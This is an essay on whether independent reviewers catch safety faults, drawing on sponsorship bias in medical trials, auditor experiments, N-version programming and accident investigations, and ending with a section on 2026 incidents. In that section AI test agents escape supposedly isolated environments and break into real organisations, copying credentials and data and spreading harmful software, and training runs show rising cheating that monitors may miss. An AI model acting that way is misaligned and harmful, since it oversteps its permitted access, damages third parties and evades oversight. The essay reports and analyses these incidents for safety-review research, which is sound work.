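An earlier edition of the review found a similar ratio. AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for family doctors, gives it as 1.24, from 14 papers covering 1,588 studies. These ratios are based on the number of favourable results, so they don't show how much sponsorship changes a drug's apparent benefit. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 papers had examined the size of this effect, but the reviewers couldn't combine them because the papers reported their data differently.

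One innocent explanation is that companies mostly pay for trials of products that already look promising, which should succeed more often even if everyone involved is impartial. But this doesn't easily explain why the review also found that the written conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did, with a ratio of 0.83. That finding is weaker evidence than the main result because it comes from only six papers and its confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.98.

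The usual checks of a trial's quality didn't explain why sponsored studies had more favourable results. A company can influence a trial in ways that these checks may not detect. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several, including how researchers frame the question and which results they report. For instance, a company could compare its new drug with a weak dose of the old one and report the results accurately. An AI developer could similarly ask reviewers to test only for dangers that it has already dealt with.

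Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence of bias "definitive". That seems too strong as a claim about what caused the difference, since nobody assigned sponsors at random. Readers still have good reason to be more cautious about a favourable result when the manufacturer paid for it.

### Auditors who work for one side

A reviewer who wants to be honest may still lean towards the client. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company under review had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors who were told they worked for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

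The cases were hypothetical, so the auditors had no real client to please. They also had reasons to be careful, because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the title on their consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias. The cases had no agreed right answers, so the lower approval rate isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

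Two further experiments, each with 112 people, measured private beliefs. Participants played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a confidential estimate of the company's value and could earn $3 if it was close to the $14 million estimated by a panel of professors. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. So the agents' estimates favoured their own side despite the confidentiality and the reward for accuracy.

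The gap didn't depend significantly on whether agents earned a fixed fee, a share of the client's gains or a chance of future business. Each payment group had only about 19 agents, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the other experiment, all agents earned a fixed fee, and getting to know the client made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased than the rest, but that could have been chance.

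The agents knew they were biased but underestimated how much. In the last experiment, 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the estimates were. A developer might show the same kind of overconfidence about a safety judgement, but here the advisers showed it.

Moore and colleagues conclude that removing partisan ties may be the only cure for biased judgement. The results from Gujarat, where better incentives made auditors much more truthful, don't necessarily conflict with this. The new system there also stopped plants from choosing their auditors, and reading an instrument leaves less room for unconscious bias than valuing a company. Paying a reviewer for accuracy may stop deliberate lies about a measurement but not correct a biased judgement.

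The experiments have limits too. The agents had to argue for their clients before giving an impartial estimate, so they may have biased their estimates to seem consistent. A safety reviewer who never has to argue for the developer might do better. The agents were also not professionals and faced no penalty for a biased estimate.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Reviewers with no ties to the developer can still all miss the same fault. The best-known evidence of shared mistakes comes from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), an experiment on redundant programs in which people wrote software rather than reviewed it.

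Researchers asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same description and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of another, thoroughly tested program.

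The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs if the failures had been independent. One program failed on 2,297 inputs and another on 97, so if their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about 0.2 inputs. They failed together on 94, although their programmers attended different universities.

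The programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults affected more than one program, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others.

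Of the 21 students who estimated their own program's reliability, half put it at 95% or lower, and most of the programs were more reliable than the students thought. This is a small counterexample to the idea that people overrate what they build. But the students had tested their programs against known answers, which people judging the risk of a catastrophe can't do.

A second program was still useful despite shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson's figures imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random also failed about 2% of the time. That is roughly 26 times the average failure rate, but in the other 98% of cases the second program gave the right answer and would have exposed the mistake. This varied widely between pairs of programs, though. For the program with 97 failures, two of the others would each have exposed only three of those failures.

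*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stresses that the experiment tested only whether failures were statistically independent. Shared faults may also be less common in other programs. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 versions of another program, in which fewer than 12% of 61 faults were correlated. Most of the correlated faults were trivial and easy to find by testing. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the written description that every programmer had used. Reviewers who all work from a developer's own list of dangers could likewise share any mistakes in it.

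Extra versions of a program used to be expensive, but language models can now write them cheaply. The software engineering blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the technique again. The low cost is also a reason to use AI models as additional safety reviewers, although Bowkis and colleagues warn that copies of one model are likely to share mistakes.

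### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in a system. Together they miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they have exactly the same blind spots.

Most pairs of reviewers are probably somewhere in between. In the middle row below, 5% of the faults are invisible to every reviewer, and the reviewers miss the rest independently. Each reviewer still misses 10% of all faults.

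| Share of faults invisible to everyone | One reviewer misses | Both of two miss | All of five miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If two reviewers share a blind spot, a developer gains more from adding one reviewer with a different background than from adding three who think like the first two. A computer security expert and a biologist may each miss more than 10% of the faults, but miss fewer of the same ones than two reviewers with similar backgrounds would.

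Comparing the reviewers' lists won't reveal their shared blind spot. Suppose a system has 100 faults and two independent reviewers each find 90. They would have about 81 in common, and multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap (90 × 90 / 81) gives the correct total of 100. If five faults are invisible to both, they would have about 85 in common, and the same calculation gives about 95, which leaves out those five. If the reviewers share all their blind spots, both list the same 90 faults, and the estimate of 90 suggests that they have found everything.

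### Choosing, paying, rechecking and reporting

The best-supported reform is the combination that Duflo and colleagues tested, in which someone other than the plant chose and paid the auditors and other people rechecked their work. There is much less evidence for changing only who pays. The medical studies suggest that the source of funding matters, but the agents on a fixed fee in Moore and colleagues' experiments were still biased towards their clients. A developer that pays into a central fund but still picks the reviewer could reward a lenient reviewer by choosing them again.

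In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay into a fund that would select and pay their assessors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. They also want limits on how long an assessor can work with one company and a protected channel for assessors to report interference.

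The evidence for limiting how long an assessor can work with one company is weaker than the evidence for the fund. Gujarat's usual system already had a three-year limit, along with required qualifications and penalties for false reports, and its auditors still routinely understated pollution. The proposal could also adopt the experiment's random rechecks, with money at stake. If a second team repeated one in five of an assessor's tests, the assessor would have a reason to do all of them carefully.

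Nobody has tested freedom to publish in a comparable experiment. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported to the regulator under both systems, so it can't show what would have happened if plants could have withheld the reports. Devji and Busse (2017) note in *Cochrane in CORR: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* that agreements letting sponsors constrain academic authors' independence are common in medicine. If reviewers aren't free to publish and they find serious faults in three of a developer's ten models, the developer can release only the other seven reports, and readers will see a perfect record. The terms that AI companies offer their evaluators therefore matter even when every evaluator is honest.

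Publishing a report may also achieve little if nobody acts on it. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator had the power to punish them. An AI developer may do nothing about a fault reported by an outsider if it faces no penalty and has a release planned for the next day.

### Harms without an agreed measure

Some AI safety claims, like pollution readings, can be checked by repeating the measurement. If a reviewer reports that a model refused 98% of a fixed set of harmful requests, another team can run the same requests and compare the results. Both teams would have to use the same version of the model and agree on what counts as a refusal, but a developer or regulator could copy the Gujarat system almost unchanged.

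Nobody can recheck a claim that the model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A second reviewer can give another estimate, but if the two disagree, no measurement can show who was wrong. Paying reviewers for agreement would then do harm, because a reviewer who privately believed the risk was 10% would earn more by reporting 1% if she expected her colleague to say 1%. Moore and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, because they scored their agents against a panel of professors who were impartial but could have been wrong about the company's value.

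The results from California also depended on workplace injuries being common enough for researchers to detect a 9% reduction across 818 sites. If the harm had been a disaster that strikes one site in 10,000 each year, a decade of records from all 818 sites would probably have contained at most one such disaster, whether or not the inspections worked.

The evidence gives good reason to expect that reports of AI test results would be more honest if independent parties selected and paid the reviewers and rechecked their work. This would plausibly also reduce bias in reviewers' judgements about unmeasured harms, by removing some of the motives for it. But none of these studies shows that independent reviewers estimate the risk of rare disasters accurately, and reviewers have missed faults that later killed people.

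Researchers could test part of this with planted faults. They would randomly assign some reviewers to a developer that chooses and pays them, and others to a central fund, then give both groups a mixture of faulty and sound models. This would show whether independence helps reviewers find faults and whether it makes them raise more false alarms. If independence increased the share of faulty models that reviewers caught from 50% to 70%, researchers would need roughly 90 reviews of faulty models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No developer releases that many models, but researchers can make the faulty ones themselves, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

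## Accident investigations in which review had failed

Accident investigators can study how a review goes wrong inside an organisation with deadlines and budgets. Planted faults don't show this, though they can show how often reviewers miss something. Investigators start from a disaster and work back to what the builders believed, who was supposed to check it, and why the check didn't help.

### Foam strikes on the Space Shuttle

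The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Just under 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing.

NASA's original requirements prohibited the external tank from shedding debris that could endanger the Shuttle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the specification for the heat shield covered only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a US penny dropped from a foot. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damage forced NASA to replace more than 300 tiles. But Columbia landed safely, and no foam strike destroyed a Shuttle in the next two decades. Managers gradually came to see foam as a maintenance problem.

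One flight in that time nearly ended in disaster because of other debris. In 1988, debris from a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis and exposed the metal skin to the heat of re-entry. The tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that the heat might otherwise have burned through.

In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off the bipod ramp, near where the tank attaches to the Shuttle, and damaged a booster. NASA's photo analysts wanted to class this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required engineers to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers instead told the tank's engineers to find the cause. The deadline for doing so fell after the next launch, and later slipped past Columbia's. At the review before the next launch, the head of the tank project argued that it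 was safe to fly because foam had not seriously damaged a Shuttle in 112 flights. He also said, incorrectly, that the ramp's design hadn't changed.

NASA's headquarters safety office, which was supposed to check the programme's judgement, also estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. The left ramp had lost foam on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures, so the office had made the risk look about ten times smaller than it was. It had counted only the 61 flights since the last loss it knew of, included the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, and assumed that no foam had come off when there were no pictures.

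The 112 flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because the ramp had probably stayed intact on most of them. The tank project counted three flights that had lost foam from the ramp and returned safely, and the Board later found six. By the method behind the rule of three, six safe returns can't rule out a 39% chance of disaster each time the ramp loses foam.

After the foam hit Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of the wing from orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. They relied on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for.

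NASA had plenty of reviewers, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Shuttle programme largely funded the safety staff who oversaw it, and that one safety official was expected to assess his own activities independently. Safety staff joined the discussions of the foam strike but said little.

Outsiders had criticised this arrangement for years. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office. In 1990, government auditors found that safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. In 1999, another team warned that the programme was using past success to justify more risk. But outside reviewers could be too reassuring. In 1996, an independent safety panel concluded that handing much of the Shuttle's operation to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks.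 The Board later found that the change had weakened NASA's safety system.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described a similar history in her study of Challenger. Hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, on several flights before they failed. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which people find a departure from the design, decide that the system can tolerate it, and then treat later cases as normal because they resemble the first. Each safe flight seems to confirm the decision, so people can come to accept a wider and wider range of damage.

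In *System Effects*, Vaughan gives three reasons why the warnings looked less clear at the time than they do now. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem. Others seemed weak because the circumstances were so unusual. For example, in January 1985, after three exceptionally cold nights, hot gas got past the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second, but engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return. The remaining signals were so frequent that people took them to mean the Shuttle was working as predicted.

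Vaughan also explains why higher-level reviewers didn't intervene. They knew about the O-rings and the foam, but relied on the project's own engineers for the analysis. Each level of review therefore passed on the judgement it was supposed to test. She calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was without anyone having to conceal it.

Richard Feynman compared flying with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the comparison was true only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that he may die, while NASA's managers believed the danger was small. If the board was right, the managers' main problem was a false belief about the risk. Schedule pressure also mattered, and the two are hard to separate, since a manager who wants to launch on time has a reason not to look closely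 at the risk.

The Board's agreement with Vaughan is not independent confirmation, because she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). But the sequence of decisions about foam is well documented and closely fits her description.

The Board recommended an independent technical authority, which would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and be the only body that could grant exceptions. It would also verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

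If such an authority had existed in October 2002, the programme's managers couldn't have decided for themselves that the foam loss wasn't an anomaly. The authority's staff would also have needed the means to run their own tests, such as firing foam at a wing panel, which the Board did after the accident. Separation from the programme would not have been enough, since the office that produced the 99% estimate was already at headquarters.

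The Board took the US Navy's reactor programme as one of its models, noting its more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the rule of three, this record is compatible with an accident rate as high as about one per 1,800 reactor-years. American civil reactors have had about one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years, so the Navy's record alone doesn't show that its approach was safer.

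### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within about four seconds, although most pilots hadn't been told that MCAS existed. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee also examined a test in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took ten seconds to respond, with a "catastrophic" result,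 so Boeing had evidence against its assumption before the aircraft carried passengers.

The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 Max to Boeing's own employees. This helps because the people who design an aircraft know it better than a regulator can, but it also makes the regulator depend on what the company chooses to pass on. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* summarises the committee's finding that Boeing withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots.

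The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Those disputes were about other safety matters, so they don't explain how the FAA came to approve MCAS, but they suggest that better information would not always have been enough.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and relied on an emergency instruction that reminded pilots how to respond but didn't mention MCAS. The second crash came less than five months after the first. In its preliminary report, quoted by Good Morning America, the committee wrote that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled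 with the public's safety".

The estimate may have been too low, though a single crash can't settle that. The chance of another crash within that time was roughly 11 to 17% at a steady rate of one every two or three years, and the estimate actually implied a lower chance because Boeing had delivered only a small part of the planned fleet. But the estimate was already alarming, so the FAA's mistake went beyond thinking the aircraft was safe. It also had to decide how much risk to accept while Boeing worked on the fix, and its managers apparently trusted the instruction to pilots too much.

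The FAA said that its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs" but promised improvements, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees may do certification work and made it an offence for managers to interfere with them.

### A safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

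Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the fire started when leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, had led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009.

Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence prepared a safety case for the aircraft that should have identified the danger. But those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to passages of the inquiry quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The work became largely a paperwork exercise and missed the main dangers.

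The 30 years were also weak evidence because the RAF had modified the Nimrod during that time, so the early years of safe flying revealed little about the aircraft that crashed. The modifications included adding equipment for refuelling in flight, which the inquiry counted among the design flaws that contributed to the fire. A hot-air duct had also burst on another Nimrod in 2004, which the inquiry thought should have been a "wake up call", as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* notes.

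QinetiQ, a separate company, was the independent adviser. It supported the safety case without having read BAE's reports, so it could hardly have challenged their reasoning. BAE had left many hazards unresolved and, according to a passage quoted by The Independent, "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazard". The customer, the Ministry of Defence, could have asked more questions but was under pressure to save money. *The Nimrod Review* describes a target of cutting the logistics organisation's output costs by 20% in five years.

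The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, according to UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The government rejected a proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases". The new name might have reminded the people writing them to look for dangers, though a team that thought the aircraft was safe could have filled in a risk case just as carelessly.

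### A bridge with a peer reviewer

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University collapsed onto a busy road, killing six people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019) that the engineering firm FIGG had miscalculated the loads on one of the joints and how much that joint could carry.

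FIGG had itself hired another company, Louis Berger, to review the design. Louis Berger didn't find the errors, and the NTSB named its inadequate review as a contributing cause. Equipment World's *NTSB* reports that the company was not on the state's list of approved reviewers for such work and lacked the required experience. It also hadn't analysed the bridge at each stage of construction, a serious omission because the bridge collapsed during construction. Louis Berger said this analysis would have taken more time and money than it had.

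The arrangement resembled the usual system in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their auditors. But the NTSB's main criticisms of Louis Berger were about its ability and what it checked, and paying it from a central fund would not have made it more experienced.

When the concrete then cracked, everyone had another chance to find the mistake. According to ISHN's *Multiple errors, inadequate peer review led to pedestrian bridge collapse in Florida*, the NTSB considered the rapid damage to the concrete clear evidence that the bridge was approaching failure. FIGG's engineer didn't recognise this and planned a repair without asking for an independent review. The bridge fell while workers were tightening steel rods in the cracked part and traffic was still passing underneath.

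The state transportation department could have checked the reviewer's qualifications but didn't. The NTSB notes that the department had delegated oversight of the project to the university and became involved mainly when problems arose. The NTSB addressed five of its 11 recommendations to the department and two to FIGG.

### Five things reviewers lacked

These reviews failed for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

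| What was lacking | Example | What would not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Boeing withheld information about MCAS from the FAA | Power to reject a design, without knowing what was wrong with it |
| Competence | Louis Berger lacked the required experience | Complete freedom to publish its findings |
| Time | Louis Berger didn't check the stages of construction | A more experienced team with the same schedule |
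| Authority | Columbia's engineers couldn't order pictures of the wing | More expertise, since they already suspected a danger |
| A fresh view of the assumptions | Those involved with the Nimrod's safety case thought the aircraft was safe anyway | A second adviser who thought the same |

Most cases fit more than one row. QinetiQ, for example, might have questioned the shared assumption if it had read the reports, and NASA's safety staff lacked both authority and the means to run tests. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a reviewer with more time would have used the extra time well.

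The distinctions still matter for anyone designing a review. An AI company could promise outside testers that it will delay a release if they find a serious danger, but the promise does little good if the testers get only three days with the model.

Shared assumptions are probably the hardest of these failures to notice. Reviewers who can't see a document or run out of time know that something is missing and can say so, but reviewers who share the builder's assumption may finish the review and sincerely report that everything is fine.

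### The Citicorp tower

Sometimes an outsider's question does lead to a correction before anyone is hurt. In 1978, a student asked William LeMessurier, structural engineer of the new 59-storey Citicorp tower in New York, about its columns, which stood at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. LeMessurier replied that they were well placed to resist winds blowing towards a corner, according to Engineers Ireland's *Citicorp Center tower*.

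The question nevertheless led LeMessurier to look again at the wind tunnel results. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that the city's building code had required engineers to consider only winds hitting a flat side of the building. He also knew that the builders had joined the steel braces with bolts instead of the stronger welds he had planned. He concluded that a storm likely to occur about once in 16 years could bring the tower down if a power cut disabled a device that reduced its sway. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) gave the first public account.

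Workers strengthened the joints at night. The building stayed in use by day, and the public knew nothing about the danger. Hurricane Ella approached New York before the workers had finished, but turned away.

Parts of this story are disputed. Morgenstern described the student as a young man whose name had been lost. KION's account names Diane Hartley, a Princeton student who had calculated for her thesis that winds blowing towards a corner put 42% more stress on the structure.

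More importantly, the tower may have been in less danger than LeMessurier thought. In *Blown away*, Duthinh used modern wind data and found that winds against a flat side put more demand on the structure than winds towards a corner. If so, the corner winds that worried LeMessurier were not the most serious load on the building, and the emergency repairs may not have been needed for the reason he gave. This doesn't show that the bolted joints were strong enough, but it means that a famous example of a successful correction could have been partly a false alarm.

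Ethics teachers have often presented LeMessurier as a model of professional responsibility. In *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, Kremer objects to the secrecy, partly because it kept other engineers from learning about the problem for almost 20 years.

### What accident reports leave out

If Hurricane Ella had destroyed the tower, investigators would have published a long report. Because the tower stood, hardly anyone heard about the problem until 1995. Faults that reviewers find earlier usually leave even less of a record, perhaps only a corrected drawing.

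This makes it impossible to estimate from accident reports how often review fails. Suppose reviewers in one industry examine 1,000 designs with a fatal flaw and catch the flaw in 950. The other 50 cause accidents. In another industry, reviewers examine 50 such designs and catch none of the flaws, so there are also 50 accidents. Investigators in both industries would find that review had failed in every accident they studied, although the first group of reviewers caught 95% of the flaws and the second caught none.

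Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. By the time of the Columbia accident, NASA had granted exceptions for 3,233 items whose failure could destroy a Shuttle and kill its crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised the number and found that NASA had left more than 36% of them unreviewed for ten years. But someone who had predicted a disaster from each exception would almost always have been wrong. Investigators could follow the history of the foam because they knew foam had hit the wing, whereas NASA's reviewers had to pick the foam out from thousands of other possible dangers.

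The Board tried to allow for this by reconstructing what people knew at each decision. It also noted that NASA had halted launches, sometimes for months, when engineers found problems they considered serious, such as faulty wiring. Those decisions may have prevented accidents, but nobody can know how many.

Accident reports can still establish that a particular kind of failure is possible and show in detail how it happened. One well-documented case is enough to prove that an independent adviser can endorse a safety case without reading the work behind it, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

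The Board did offer one comparison of failure rates. The Aerospace Corporation, which is separate from the rocket manufacturers and has no schedule or cost targets to meet, checks US Air Force rockets before launch. The Board credited it with reducing engineering errors and reported a failure probability of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and amount of testing. To find out how much of the difference came from the checks, someone would have to judge which of the faults found by Aerospace's reviewers would have destroyed a rocket.

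## What AI developers believed about safety, and what happened

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Later that year, OpenAI shelved a model because of its own test results, and Anthropic gave its newest model a worse risk rating than the previous model. Both companies have published a lot about these events, so outsiders can compare some of their safety judgements with what happened next.

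### OpenAI's isolated test agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that act on a computer by themselves, could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so it relied on keeping the agents off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test.

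What OpenAI's staff did before the break-in is better evidence of what they believed than the company's description of the test environment as "highly isolated", which it wrote afterwards, on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents in one of these tests. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day.

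Both decisions imply that staff thought the risk of continuing was acceptable, but not how low they thought it was.

Agents had already reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the activity's significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled the problem on 5 July. OpenAI therefore had useful feedback, but it didn't reach the people making the safety judgement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. That is fair to the company as a whole but may be unfair to the staff on call in June. Judging their decision would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

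Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. By then, nine days had passed since the break-in began and 55 days since the agents first reached the internet without permission.

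### A warning two days earlier

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new family of models, is dated 9 July, two days before the break-in. It states that in tests the models couldn't carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against "hardened targets". An unreleased research model that the card didn't cover was responsible for most of the attack. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the card, reproduced one of the attack methods and copied some private data to a public page. This contradicts the card only if Hugging Face was a hardened target and repeating another agent's attack counts as an autonomous attack.

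OpenAI also warned in the card that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, and this warning now looks accurate. In one example, the model copied stored credentials to another machine without authorisation. OpenAI added that the absolute rates were low, but a serious incident can still be likely at low rates if agents carry out enough tasks. The agents in July also shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could help many others.

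After the break-in, OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It found this with a monitor it had improved using lessons from the incident, and the monitor it had in June might have missed much of the increase.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. This is a reason to think the products were safer than the tests. An outsider could check part of the claim by running those safeguards on recordings of the agents' actions, but the agents might have tried something else if the safeguards had been on in July.

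### Anthropic's sealed tests

The report of OpenAI's incident led Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude took part in hacking exercises run by an outside company, Irregular. Claude was supposed to break into invented organisations on a closed network, but it also broke into three real ones.

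The prior belief is on record because the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The earliest incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed the problem for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected the break-ins either.

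Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. Four of the six involved the same organisation. An employee who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. It would have been much easier to check whether the test machines could connect to the internet. Anthropic lists careful checks of this kind among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

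This case doesn't fit the argument that safety feedback is scarce by nature. Somebody could have checked at any time whether the test machines had internet access and got a definite answer. Probably nobody checked because each company thought it already knew.

OpenAI has reported that its models also reached the internet during tests at Irregular that should have been isolated. Two leading developers thus wrongly believed that tests run by the same contractor were isolated, which is weaker evidence of a general tendency than two unrelated mistakes would be.

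### How Anthropic explains the incidents

Anthropic thinks the three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told that everything it could reach was part of a simulation. It is also cautiously optimistic because each incident involved a different model, and only the newest stopped when it identified its target as real.

The first explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, but it never stopped because of this. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on the public internet, where the software ran on 15 real systems. The model had considered that this might be a real attack, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

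The comparison between models is very weak evidence, as Anthropic acknowledges. If the models didn't differ and one of the three happened to stop, it would be the newest one a third of the time.

Anthropic also has an interest in how people classify the incidents. An operational failure suggests that contractors need better checks, while an alignment failure would cast doubt on the models Anthropic sells. Its explanation could still be right, and Anthropic itself published the details that count against that explanation.

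### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also publishes ratings of the risk that its models will act against their developers' or users' intentions. The 2026 ratings are in words rather than numbers.

| Month | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
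| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

The February rating, from an Anthropic report, was specifically about sabotage. The June rating comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a fuller version of the Opus 5 rating: "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". So Anthropic already thought the risk had risen while its main rating was still "very low".

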